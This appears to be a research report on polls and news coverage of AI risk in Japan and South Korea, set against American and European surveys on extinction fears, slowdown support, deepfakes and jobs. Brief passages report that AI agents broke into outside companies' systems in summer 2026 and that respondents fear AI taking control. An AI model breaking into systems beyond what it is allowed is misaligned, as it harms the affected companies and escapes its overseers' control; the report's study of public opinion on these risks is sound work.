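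No poll from Japan or South Korea between July and early November 2026 appears to have asked about AI running out of control, human extinction or slowing AI development, although a small or little-publicised one may exist. The most recent direct evidence for South Korea is therefore three years old. It predates the country's AI law and the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into the systems of outside companies, so it is not known whether South Koreans have become more frightened since then.

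South Korean news organisations did report on American fears. A broadcaster and a newspaper there published two of the clearest accounts of the September 2026 US polls.

### How Americans and Europeans answered in September 2026

The American question closest to Asahi's came from the broadcaster CNN and the polling company SSRS, which surveyed 1,206 adults on 16 and 17 September. According to Segye Ilbo's *AI가 무섭다”…美 10명 중 9명, 기술 발전에 ‘기대보다 우려’*, 88% were concerned that AI could one day surpass human intelligence, while 12% looked forward to it. The 88% figure is ten points above the Japanese one, but when Ipsos asked in 2023 whether AI products made people nervous, the two countries were 40 points apart. The two publics seem to differ much less about superhuman AI than about current AI products.

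The two polls asked different questions, so the real difference could be larger or smaller than ten points. Asahi's respondents only had to say whether they saw a threat. CNN's chose between concern and hopeful expectation, and someone who felt neither strongly would probably have chosen concern. Almost as many Americans (87%) said they were concerned about data centre construction, so general unease about AI may have raised both American figures.

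The polls were also taken at different times. By mid-September, the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, a researcher at Anthropic had resigned over the danger of extinction, and the summer's incidents had been in the news for weeks. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. Japanese voters answered Asahi's questionnaire before any of this. The Japanese figures might have been higher in September, or the American figure might have been closer to them in the spring.

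In Japan, older people are more pessimistic than younger people. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Americans under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over in a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

The bluntest question about extinction was in a poll for Politico, an American political news outlet, which the firm Public First ran online from 13 to 15 September. The answers ranged from no risk at all to the view that AI will "almost certainly destroy humanity", in the English wording from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). SBS News, the South Korean broadcaster, reported the full results for the 2,064 Americans polled. 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate risk, for a total of 63%.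 Another 15% saw very little risk, 7% saw none and 15% didn't know.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language site, reports that 55% to 65% of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% to 33% saw very little or none. On average across the six countries, 12% thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed, so Americans were unusually likely to choose the most extreme answer.

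These questions asked respondents to judge how large the danger is, so they were harder to agree with out of politeness than the 2023 extinction statement. It is therefore striking that so many people in Europe and North America saw at least a moderate risk. The six countries did not include Japan or South Korea, and the Asahi figure does not fill this gap, because calling superhuman AI a threat is a much weaker claim than seeing a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Deltapoll's 2023 survey still seems to be the only one that asked people in Japan, South Korea and the West the same question about extinction.

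Wording also affected the American results. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The share who saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll was ten points lower, although the two polls were published within about two weeks of each other. These results are compatible, because people can be concerned about a danger they consider small. The CBS News poll of 16 to 18 September asked separately about loss of control and deliberate misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

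### Slowing AI down

Asking people whether AI development should slow down is a stricter test of worry than asking whether AI is a threat, because people who want a slowdown have to accept that AI's benefits would come later. American pollsters have worded the slowdown question in four different ways.

| Poll | Choice offered | Answers of Americans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | SBS News |
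| Quinnipiac | Pause, slow down, keep the present pace or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up | Elbalad News |
| Reuters and Ipsos | Slowing down is a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
| Associated Press and NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly | Los Angeles Times |

When people could also choose to slow down, support for a pause was 18 points lower than when they could only pause or continue, and hardly anyone wanted to go faster. CBS News likewise found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Support for a pause in Politico's other five countries was similar to the American level, ranging from 45.1% to 50.8% according to Irtafax. Germany's figure was the lowest, based on a list of country results in 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев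 перед искусственным интеллектом*. The list matches Irtafax's range but wrongly labels the numbers as the share of people who see a risk. Germany had also been the most hesitant of the nine countries about the extinction statement in 2023.

Some American pollsters asked about the trade-off between AI safety and staying ahead of other countries. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Quinnipiac found that 81% put safety before leading the race, though 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. Most respondents to CBS News believed that the country had to develop AI faster than China, but also wanted development to slow down. About 8 in 10 adults in the Associated Press survey considered it extremely or very important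 for the government to keep AI under human control, a finding also reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Pollsters would learn more about views on catastrophic risk by putting this choice to people in Japan and South Korea than by asking again whether AI is a threat. The answers could differ from American ones in either direction. Americans might feel able to slow down because the leading companies are in their country. People in a country that is trying to catch up might be less willing to wait, or they might be more willing, since a pause at the frontier would mainly restrain foreign companies and give domestic companies time to close the gap.

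## The worries that rank higher: deepfakes, jobs and falling behind

People can fear superhuman AI when a pollster mentions it and still care more about scams or their jobs. The best evidence comes from surveys in which the same people answer questions about several AI risks. In Japan, false information and crime rank near the top in such surveys. In South Korea, pollsters have found widespread worry about jobs, skills and inequality. No published result from these surveys covers human extinction or loss of control, so they can show which everyday worries are common but not whether people rank catastrophe below them.

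### Several risks put to the same people in Japan

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) asked about the longest list of risks. For the 2026 edition of its annual white paper, it surveyed 1,236 people in Japan aged 15 to 69 online in January and February 2026, according to 客観日本's *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026). Respondents judged eleven possible consequences of using AI. The white paper chapter *人間の情報行動・情報空間とAI* (2026) reports their answers.

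The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, ran a postal survey that let people choose any number of concerns about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The Japan News' *89% seek regulation of AI-generated misinformation in Japan* (2024) reports the results. Japan's Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, surveyed only people who already use generative AI, and 客観日本's *10代中心55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026) describes their worries. In *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, a study in a Waseda University journal, Tanibe (2026) asked people how much they agreed that the spread of AI would bring each of six risks.

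| Survey | When and who | Question | Main answers | Was catastrophe an option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry | January–February 2026, 1,236 people aged 15–69, online | How much of a risk is each of eleven things? | Mistaking a fake for the real thing came first; harm to life or property through AI's misjudgement and criminal misuse were also high | No |
| Consumer Commission | February 2026, 1,442 users of generative AI aged 10 and over, online | What worries you about using generative AI? | False information, breaches of privacy and weaker thinking, about 60% each | Not among the reported answers |
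| Tanibe | December 2024, 1,000 people aged 20–69, online | Will the spread of AI bring each of six risks? | Risks that nobody had imagined, 65.8%; unemployment and excessive trust in AI rated about equally | No |
| Yomiuri Shimbun | March–April 2024, nationwide, by post | What concerns you about the use and spread of generative AI? (several answers allowed) | Criminal misuse 65%, unintended spread of false information 63%, spread of false information 60%, weaker thinking and judgement 50% | Not among the reported answers |

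Fakes came first on the ministry's list, but only narrowly. Between 65% and 75% of respondents saw a risk in each of the eleven items, so the average respondent saw a risk in seven or eight of them. People who answer like this are mostly agreeing that AI has many dangers, and they can worry about deepfakes and other risks at the same time. If the ministry had added an item on loss of control, a similar share might well have seen a risk there too. The list also left out unemployment, so it can't be used to compare fear for jobs with fear of fakes.

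The ministry reports that worry about each item had grown since its survey a year earlier, and that fewer people answered "don't know". On average, worry rose by about eight points and "don't know" answers fell by about nine. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who saw a risk barely moved, from about 77% to 78%. The comparison is loose, because the ministry added one item and began to include people aged 15 to 19. Still, much of the apparent increase may come from people who formed an opinion for the first time and divided in much the same way as everyone else.

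The Yomiuri survey shows how much results can depend on the type of question. When asked directly, 86% of respondents feared that AI-generated falsehoods could manipulate public opinion. When the same people chose their concerns from a list, 63% picked the unintended spread of false information and 60% picked its spread in general. Some may have picked only one of these, so the drop from 86% could be smaller than 23 points. It is reasonable to expect a similar drop for catastrophic risk. In the 2026 Asahi poll, 78% of voters saw a threat in superhuman AI when asked directly, but fewer would probably have picked that threat from a list.

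The Consumer Commission's results need the most caution. The commission surveyed 103 men and 103 women in each of seven age groups, from teenagers to people over 70, so the overall results don't reflect the real age mix of AI users. It also left out non-users, who may avoid AI because they are worried about it. Of those surveyed, 57% said AI had made their lives better and only 1.5% said worse. But about 60% were worried about false information, so good personal experience with AI doesn't seem to remove worries about its effects on society.

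### The risk that nobody had imagined

Respondents agreed most with the item saying that AI could bring risks nobody had imagined, the only one on Tanibe's list broad enough to include catastrophe. Tanibe explains this with a well-known idea in the psychology of risk, that people react to how unfamiliar a danger is as well as how dreadful it seems. In this explanation, AI changes so fast that people fear an unforeseen harm more than any particular one.

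If that is right, most of the 65.8% were expressing uncertainty and had no specific disaster in mind. But anyone who did fear that AI would escape human control had no better item to choose, because the other five were about overtrust, unemployment, weaker minds, weaker relationships and damage to human dignity. The result therefore doesn't show whether fear of catastrophe was common or rare.

Respondents who knew more about science were more likely to expect unimagined risks, but no more likely to expect the specific ones. People who felt AI was close to their daily lives were less likely to expect unimagined risks. Both links were weak. The twelve characteristics Tanibe examined, including age, sex and beliefs about how AI works, together explained only 11% of the differences between people's answers.

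Tanibe suggests that the vague worry may fade as AI products spread. They have since spread quickly. 総務省's *個人におけるAI利用* (2026) reports that the share of people who had used generative AI rose from 26.7% to 58.8% in a year. 客観日本 notes that it still rose to 52.2% without the teenagers who were new to the survey. Worry about the risks the ministry named did not fall over that year, but the ministry did not ask about unimagined risks, so its survey can't show whether Tanibe is right.

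The same people mildly favoured developing a single AI system that could do many kinds of intellectual work, with an average answer of 3.58 on a scale from 1 (developers should not pursue this) to 5 (they should). Tanibe intended this item to represent artificial general intelligence, but its wording didn't suggest that such a system might surpass people. The Asahi question did suggest this, and most voters saw a threat. Japanese respondents may like the idea of versatile AI as long as it doesn't surpass people.

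In a separate part of the study, Tanibe asked how likely nine data-related risks were and how bad they would be. Respondents thought it most likely that developers would train AI on what users type into it (3.86 on a five-point scale), but they considered this the least bad of the nine (3.20) and leaks caused by outside attacks the worst (3.97). Most questions about worry mix likelihood and severity, so a low level of worry can mean that people don't expect something to happen or that they wouldn't much mind if it did. Few people would be indifferent to human extinction, so if it came last on a Japanese list of worries, the most likely reason would be that people doubted it would happen.

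Tanibe recruited respondents from a web panel and warns that the percentages may not hold for the whole population. The ranking of the risks is somewhat more reliable than the exact percentages, because the same people rated every risk.

### False information before and after an election

In a Yomiuri survey in Japan, 91% of respondents feared manipulation by AI-generated false information (Ziegler 2026, *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI-generierte Falschinformationen*). That is five points more than in the spring of 2024, though a small change in the survey wording could account for the difference.

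Yomiuri found similar levels of worry in 2025 when it asked about falsehoods on social media without specifying AI. In a postal survey that spring, 84% of 2,012 respondents worried that these falsehoods would affect how people voted, according to The Asia Business Daily's *88% Respond That Strengthening Fact-Checking Is Necessary*. Asia News Network's *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media* (2025) reports that in another Yomiuri survey that autumn, 91% worried that such falsehoods could influence election results and 7% did not. Worry about AI adds to an existing fear about elections and social media, and some of the 91% in 2026 would probably have worried about false information even without AI video.

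Japanese voters had also seen AI-made videos themselves. Before the general election of 8 February 2026, one YouTube channel carried about 240 of them in the style of news programmes, with nearly 90 million views in total. The Japan News' *Misleading AI Videos Mimic Japanese News Programs Ahead of Lower House Election* (2026) describes a 15-second clip from the channel in which an invented elderly woman attacks an opposition politician in a television studio. Some viewers wished her a long life in the comments. The videos' creator, a real estate businessman in Osaka, said he did not intend to deceive anyone.

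Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University surveyed 1,793 voters online in the three days from election night. About half (921) had come across at least one of five false claims, and about 80% of those, or roughly four in ten of all the voters surveyed, had believed what they saw or heard, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026). The survey shows that the fear of manipulation has a basis in recent events, but it doesn't measure the effect of AI because it covered falsehoods of any origin.

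Jiji Press' *70 Pct of Japanese Sense Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) reports a foreign ministry poll in which 68.0% of respondents felt that disinformation about international affairs was spreading online. A Japanese voter can therefore see deepfakes as a danger to her savings, to elections and to national security. Loss of control over AI is further from her daily life. She may have read about AI agents breaking into companies' computers, but she is unlikely to know anyone they harmed.

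The clearest evidence on South Korean concern about false information comes from a survey by the media regulator and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a research institute. They asked 4,324 smartphone users aged 18 to 72 about their use of AI in 2025. Qazinform's *South Korea embraces AI* (2026) reports that the share who believed AI could be used to spread false information rose by 9.6 percentage points in a year, and the share concerned about its use in crime rose by 9 points. Both increases are large, but without the actual percentages we can't tell whether these worries were already common or are still held by a minority.

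The two increases are almost the same size, which suggests a general rise in unease more than a reaction to one scandal. More South Koreans were also using generative AI (38.9% had done so in 2025), and some may have learned firsthand how easily it produces convincing fakes. As in Japan, part of the increase might come from people who previously had no opinion.

### Fear for jobs in South Korea

Many South Koreans expect AI to threaten their own work, but estimates of how many vary widely. S&P Global surveyed 1,000 South Korean internet users in June 2025, and 67% agreed with the statement "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job" (*Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses*, 2026). The figure was 68% in India, 47% in China and 45% in the United States, where the survey took place three months earlier.

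Most South Koreans agreed, but few did so strongly. A third of Indians agreed strongly, more than twice the South Korean share, so fewer than one in six South Koreans did. At least half of South Koreans therefore agreed only somewhat. Age made little difference in South Korea, where seven in ten of those aged 25 to 44 agreed, as did 67% of those aged 55 and over. Only 35% of older Americans agreed. Older South Koreans have fewer working years left in which AI could replace them, so some may have been expressing a general unease about work.

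An earlier survey in ten countries produced a much lower figure. *Will AI steal my job?* (Yoon, 2024) reports that 35.4% of South Koreans saw AI and other new technologies as a possible threat to their jobs. The share was higher only in Italy (39.1%), and was much lower in Germany (21.1%) and Denmark (18.3%). Japan was not included. A South Korean social policy institute ran the survey with four European universities. According to *A Comparative Study of Citizen Perceptions of Societal Challenges in Welfare States* (Shin, Woo and colleagues, 2024), YouGov surveyed adults online in February 2024, aiming for 2,000 in each country except the United States, where the target was 4,000.

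The two surveys also differ on how South Koreans compare with Americans. In the ten-country survey, 35% of Americans saw a threat, almost the same share as in South Korea. In S&P's surveys, the South Korean share was 22 points higher. S&P asked about fear of what could happen "someday", which is easy to share, but Americans answered the same statement, so the wording may explain only part of the gap. South Korean worry may also have grown faster between early 2024 and mid-2025, when the use of generative AI rose by 22 points in a year by S&P's count. The safest conclusion is that South Koreans worry about their jobs at least as much as people in other rich countries do, and possibly much more.

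Lack of confidence seems to be part of the reason. In the ten-country survey, 56.9% of South Koreans felt sufficiently trained in digital technology for their work, the second-lowest share, compared with 71.9% in Britain. Yet South Koreans were the most likely to use generative AI regularly at work (15.6%). The Korean researchers who analysed the results concluded that South Koreans tend to underestimate their abilities. They may instead be judging themselves against very capable colleagues, in which case training everyone would not make them feel safer.

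The job market gives young people a more immediate reason to worry. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, polled 1,000 people aged 19 to 34 who had a job or were looking for one. The Korea Times reports that 53.9% thought AI was likely to replace or reduce the need for workers in their current or desired job within five years. The share was 63.8% among those looking for work and 49.4% among those with a job. It was 58.4% among office workers, managers and professionals, and about 46% among manual workers.

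The results came out in August 2026, when young people were already finding it harder to get jobs at large companies. At 113 large companies that published the figures, new hires had fallen by 15.3% since 2023. AI may not be the cause, since the shift towards older staff was sharpest in businesses that depend on domestic demand, such as shops, restaurants and construction, and the Federation's own poll found less fear of AI in construction than in finance or information technology. But young people who can't get a first interview have little reason to separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy.

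### Why labour shortage may make Japan different

Japanese workers appear less worried about their jobs than South Koreans. In the Dentsu Soken survey of June 2026, about three in ten feared losing work to AI or robots, according to the headline in Mynavi News. This is less than half the South Korean figure from S&P, although the questions and samples differed. Neither the S&P survey nor the ten-country survey included Japan, so there is no recent direct comparison of the two countries.

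Japanese workers are calm about AI even though they and American workers expect it to replace a similar share of jobs. Researchers from the Bank of Japan, the Bank of Korea and the recruitment company Indeed asked full-time workers in Japan and the United States what share of jobs generative AI would replace. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that both groups expected it to replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five years. Over ten years, the Japanese expected 30% and the Americans 33%.

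The labour shortage may explain why such forecasts cause less alarm in Japan. Its population is ageing and shrinking, and many employers can't fill their vacancies. If AI takes over part of a job that nobody has applied for, no one is dismissed. Workers who do lose their jobs can also hope to find new ones quickly. In a country where many people apply for each good job, workers are more likely to see AI as added competition.

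Some evidence supports this explanation. In Yomiuri's 2024 survey, 45% of respondents hoped that generative AI would help solve labour shortages, second only to the 53% who hoped for more efficient work. In 総務省's *令和8年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026), the foreword to the white paper, the communications minister presents AI as a possible remedy for labour shortages in regions with ageing populations, but also lists harm to employment among its risks.

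In an experiment, the researchers from the two central banks and Indeed also told some workers that experts expected AI to replace 14% of existing jobs and told others that it could replace 47%, then compared how their views changed. Japanese workers who raised their estimates became more willing to use AI at work. For each extra percentage point of jobs they expected AI to replace within a year, their intention to use it rose by 4.9 points. They also expected more investment in the economy. American workers did not become more interested in using AI, and those with degrees became more pessimistic about the demand for labour.

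These results could mean that Japanese workers see automation partly as an opportunity. They could equally reflect fear, because a worker who learns that AI could replace half of all jobs has a good reason to master it before her colleagues do. The researchers suggest, more simply, that the Japanese workers had more catching up to do. Only 31% of them used generative AI in their private lives, compared with 69% of the Americans.

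Ageing alone can't explain why people in Japan are more relaxed about automation than South Koreans, because South Korea is also ageing fast. Shin and colleagues cite a projection that by 2060 it will have nearly 90 older people for every 100 of working age, the highest ratio among the advanced economies in the G20. Whether people can find good jobs now seems to matter more, and young South Koreans are competing for a shrinking number of places at large companies. Asking Japanese workers in different occupations the same question would be a better test. If this explanation is right, care workers and lorry drivers, whose employers struggle to recruit, should worry less than office staff whose jobs are easier to fill.

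Even in Japan, people worry that AI will cause unemployment. Tanibe's respondents rated it about as likely as excessive trust in AI, and women rated it higher than men did. The labour shortage may make people less afraid of losing their own jobs without convincing them that AI is harmless to employment in general.

### Falling behind other people

In South Korea, fear for jobs is closely tied to fear of falling behind. In October 2025 the Korea Press Foundation published a poll of 1,000 people in which 67.2% felt uneasy about failing to acquire AI-related skills at work. IANS's *Nearly 60 pc of S. Koreans fear lagging behind in AI-driven investment* reports that 59.1% were also uneasy about falling behind in using AI for investment advice, rising to 64.5% among people in their thirties. These people worry that others will use AI better than they do, but they aren't asking for less of it.

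Young workers have mixed views of AI. In the Federation of Korean Industries poll, 64.7% said AI helped them improve their expertise and career prospects, but 53.6% said differences in AI skills could leave them behind their competitors, and 67.7% expected such differences to widen gaps in income and careers among young people. These views are compatible because a tool that improves everyone's work can still harm those who improve more slowly than their rivals.

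KISDI found a similar difference between what people expected for the country and for themselves in a survey with the science ministry and nine academic associations. Over about a year, they asked 2,067 people aged 15 to 69 how AI would affect the country over ten years. According to The Korea Times' *AI transition to benefit Korean economy*, 65.7% expected the economy to grow, but only 41.1% expected a better quality of life for themselves and their families, and 24.5% expected better household finances. Most (71.1%) expected AI to widen gaps in wealth and pay.

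Taken together, these answers mean that at least 41% of respondents expected AI to grow the economy without improving their own household's finances, and at least 37% expected both growth and wider gaps. Many South Koreans therefore think AI will succeed but other people will get most of the benefit.

| Survey | When and who | Question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of Korean Industries | August 2026, 1,000 people aged 19–34 working or looking for work | Will AI replace or reduce your current or desired job within five years? Could gaps in AI skills leave you behind? | 53.9% likely; 53.6% yes | The Korea Times |
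| Media regulator and KISDI | AI use in 2025, 4,324 smartphone users aged 18–72 | Could people use AI to spread false information? Does its use in crime concern you? | Up 9.6 points and 9 points in a year | Qazinform |
| Korea Press Foundation | October 2025, 1,000 people | Are you uneasy about failing to acquire AI skills at work, or about lagging in AI-aided investment? | 67.2% and 59.1% uneasy | IANS |
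| S&P Global | June 2025, 1,000 internet users | Are you afraid AI could someday eliminate your job? | 67% agreed | S&P Global |
| Ten-country study | February 2024, target of 2,000 adults | Do AI and other new technologies threaten your job? | 35.4% agreed | Yoon |
| KISDI, science ministry and academic associations | Over about a year, 2,067 people aged 15–69 | What will AI do over ten years? | 65.7% economic growth, 24.5% better household finances, 71.1% wider gaps | The Korea Times |

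The questions in this table are paraphrased, except S&P's, which closely follows the original statement. None of the reported results concerns extinction or loss of control. The pollsters were mostly economic or media organisations with an interest in the subjects they asked about. The Federation, for example, represents employers and asked young people about jobs and ways of supporting them. South Koreans may well worry more about work than about catastrophe, but surveys like these would show widespread worry about work either way.

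The percentages also can't be placed in a single ranking. The Federation asked people what they thought was likely within five years, while the Press Foundation asked whether they felt uneasy, which is much easier to agree with. So although 67.2% were uneasy about skills and 53.9% expected AI to affect their jobs, South Koreans don't necessarily worry more about skills than about jobs.

### Falling behind other countries

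Someone who fears falling behind her colleagues may not want her country to win an AI race. She might prefer free training, or rules that protect her from dismissal. Faster national progress could even hurt her by giving her employer better tools to replace her. Politicians can mistake her fear for a fear that the country is falling behind, because people with either fear talk about "keeping up".

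The two worries also have different implications for catastrophic risk. Voters who care most about national competitiveness might resist limits on frontier AI, while those who care most about their own jobs might welcome a slower pace, or might not care how the most advanced models develop as long as they can learn to use the current ones.

Surveys in both countries cover personal fears in detail but reveal very little about fears for the nation. KISDI's 65.7% figure reflects what people expect for the economy, and people can expect growth without wanting the government to pursue it regardless of the consequences. No pollster in either country appears to have recently asked people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead, as Reuters and Ipsos did in the United States. None seems to have asked recently whether people would accept weaker safeguards to help domestic companies catch up with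 American or Chinese ones, either.

The ambition to compete is easier to find in government plans. In August 2025 South Korea's government announced plans to spend a record 35.3 trillion won on research and development across all fields in 2026, to raise productivity and create new sources of growth. Japan's communications ministry compares the public's use of generative AI with use in the United States, Germany and China. The gap has narrowed, but the Japanese still use it less, especially those aged 30 and over. Officials may see this as a national weakness, but the comparison doesn't show that the public is worried about it.

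The public may share its government's ambitions, and pollsters may simply not have asked. South Koreans in the ten-country survey were more worried than average about globalisation, so concern about foreign competition there would not be surprising, but that question covered far more than technology. For now, there is even less polling to support the claim that voters in either country want to win the AI race than to support the claim that they are indifferent to catastrophe.

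### AI among other public problems

Concern about AI also competes with worries unrelated to technology. In a Japanese government survey of 1,534 people that began in November 2025, 68% named China's growing military power and its activities near Japan as their main security worry, up from 61% in 2023. North Korea's nuclear missiles had previously ranked first, according to Reuters' *China tops Japanese public's security worries in latest government poll* (2026). The survey shows that Japanese politicians who want to talk about national threats have more familiar ones than AI to choose from, although the reported results don't cover AI, so how it would have ranked is unknown.

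The ten-country survey in 2024 measured concern about automation (including AI), globalisation, immigration, war and climate change. Shin and colleagues found that South Koreans were generally less concerned about these challenges than people in the other countries. The exception was climate change, which worried South Koreans the most. They were also more comfortable than average with driverless cars and with AI that diagnoses illness. Their concern about climate change shows that they can worry about a slow, global danger, but they may not yet see AI as one.

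AI ranks higher as a public concern in the most recent international survey. In June 2026 GZERO Media (2026) reported a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan but not South Korea. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries. A year earlier, in the European and American survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, AI had ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. The two surveys covered different countries, and the newer one asked about the future, which favours a technology that people expect to grow, but some of the difference may reflect a real rise in public concern.

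Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns in the Public First survey, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This is the best evidence so far that people do not always rank loss of control below more practical dangers when a survey lets them mention it.

It is unclear how far the GZERO finding applies to Japan, because GZERO gives only combined results for the 15 countries. Japanese respondents made up a small part of the total, and a public so worried about China might well rank rivalry between countries above AI. A separate figure for Japan, with respondents' own descriptions of their fears, would be more useful for judging how highly people there rank catastrophic risk than more polls about deepfakes.

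## What newspapers and broadcasters report about AI danger

Hardly anyone in Japan or South Korea has encountered an AI system that escaped human control, so people learn about the danger largely from the news. Researchers have found that much of the AI news in South Korea concerns companies, products and shares. There is less evidence about Japanese coverage. None of the studies described below measured how much of the coverage concerned catastrophic risk, so it is hard to say whether news coverage is the step at which public worry fails to lead to law.

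### How researchers measure news salience

Researchers can measure how prominent a danger is in the news by searching the archives of selected outlets for AI stories, deciding which danger each story is about, and tracking each danger's share of the total over time. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) applies much of this method across countries, using a list of risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The shares differed significantly between countries for every type of risk except privacy and security.

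Researchers usually find South Korean news articles through BIGKinds, the Korea Press Foundation's news archive. Some use Naver instead, because most South Koreans read news through search engines and similar services. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) cites a 2022 report that put the share at 69%, compared with an average of 33% across 46 countries. In Japan, researchers usually search the national newspapers' own databases, such as the Yomiuri Shimbun's Yomidas.

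The results depend heavily on the search term. In Korean headlines "AI" can also mean avian influenza, so Park, Kim and Kim (2022), in *언론은 인공지능(AI)을 어떻게 다루는가?*, had to remove stories about bird flu. Kim and Jung's narrower search, for articles containing the phrase "generative AI", would have missed any story about extinction that didn't use it.

Foreign news is harder to account for. Suppose a Seoul newspaper prints 50 stories in a month about AI escaping human control. Forty are agency reports from Washington about American companies and senators, and the other ten are by its own reporters, about what South Korea's science ministry should do. A simple count gives 50, the same as if all of them had been about the ministry. The agency reports do remind readers of the danger, but they raise few questions that a South Korean minister would have to answer.

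### What Korean newspapers covered

Park and colleagues compared 11,116 AI headlines from six South Korean newspapers with 6,179 from American ones, all published between March 2016 and February 2021. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, and found seven Korean topics and six American ones, none of which was human extinction. The Korean topics were national strategy for a "fourth industrial revolution", digital platforms, training skilled people, developing practical systems, chatbots, voice-controlled speakers and the board game Go. The American topics included disinformation on social media, robots and the future of work, and the rivalry with China.

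Korean headlines often used the word "robot" near words for household use and technology, while American headlines often used it near "job", "killer" and "automation". Park and colleagues conclude that American journalists discussed AI's effects on society, while Korean journalists mostly reported product launches, sometimes in a way that resembled advertising for large companies.

The choice of newspapers probably exaggerates this contrast. The Maeil Business Newspaper, a financial daily, supplied 41% of the Korean headlines, while the New York Times supplied 66% of the American ones. Comparing the Wall Street Journal with Maeil, or the New York Times with the liberal Hankyoreh, might have shown a smaller difference.

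*Frame Analysis of News Reports on AI* (Choi and Cho, 2024) covered eleven national dailies and left out the financial press. Choi and Cho used BIGKinds to find 1,157 articles with "AI" in the headline, published from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 30 June 2023. They took every third article, dropped duplicates and articles they couldn't open, and sorted the remaining 338 by main subject. Economic and industrial effects came first, at 53.0%, so business dominated general newspapers too. Law and policy accounted for 17.8%, effects on society, culture and education for 13.3%, and human interest or conflict for 12.1%.

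Choi and Cho had no separate category for jobs, misinformation or catastrophe. They could have put an article about extinction under law, society or conflict. But they drew up their categories after reading the articles, so they would probably have noticed a large group of stories about catastrophe.

They also rated the tone of each article's body text, and found 91.1% neutral, 7.4% negative and 1.5% positive. Of the 25 negative articles, 18 were about society, culture and education, and three were about the economy. Readers of these newspapers therefore saw little alarm of any kind, although a neutral report that a famous scientist fears extinction can still frighten people.

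Two people coded the articles and checked their agreement on 40 of them with a common formula, 2M ÷ (N₁ + N₂), where M is the number of matching decisions and N₁ and N₂ are the number of decisions each person made. If they had agreed on 34 of the 40, the result would be 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. The formula does not correct for agreement by chance, and two people who assigned subjects at random, in the proportions Choi and Cho found, would agree about 35% of the time.

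Coverage also varies with a newspaper's political leaning. Mikyung Chang of Korea University compared 584 articles published over the same seven months in the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*). The Chosun Ilbo mostly presented AI as a source of growth and competitiveness. The Hankyoreh was more likely to present it as a crisis, but it stressed lost jobs, fake news, breaches of privacy and growing dependence on AI. This suggests that even its readers learned mainly about everyday harms.

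Kim and Jung's collection is by far the largest, with 56,468 articles published by 115 outlets between January 2023 and June 2024. A topic model sorted the articles' 1.78 million sentences, and the six largest topics were corporate business, robots, new business models, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company profits and share investment. These commercial topics together made up only about 12% of all sentences, so the result doesn't show that nearly all coverage was commercial.

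Kim and Jung compared the wording of each topic with the definitions of 22 risks, which did not include extinction. They measured cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two texts use similar language and near 0 when they have little in common. In the news, cybersecurity had the highest score (0.576), followed by misuse (0.558), industry disruption (0.518), governance (0.510) and hallucination, meaning false output (0.508).

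"Governance" included human control of AI, but also compatibility between systems and scattered data. An article about a bank organizing its customer records could have raised the governance score. The scores also measure similarity in wording, not frequency, so 0.510 doesn't mean that half the coverage was about governance.

### What Japanese newspapers covered

*どのような文が一般社会とも共有されるのか？* (2026), by Chen and Hodošček of Osaka University, is the closest thing to a general study of AI news in Japan. It compares sentences about AI from specialist publications with sentences from newspapers. The specialist sentences most similar to newspaper language were about AI's links to industry and society, its products, its progress and its risks. Risk is therefore a subject that specialists and newspapers share, but this finding doesn't distinguish the risk of faulty products from the risk of losing control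 of AI.

Maruyama's *An Analysis of Newspaper Editorials Regarding the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* examines editorial responses to the plan, which Japan's cabinet approved in 2025. The most prominent themes were national strategy, economic growth and competition between countries, but risks and malicious use also came up persistently. The editorials divided mainly between promoting AI and strictly managing its risks, and secondarily between concern for industry and concern for individual rights and safety.

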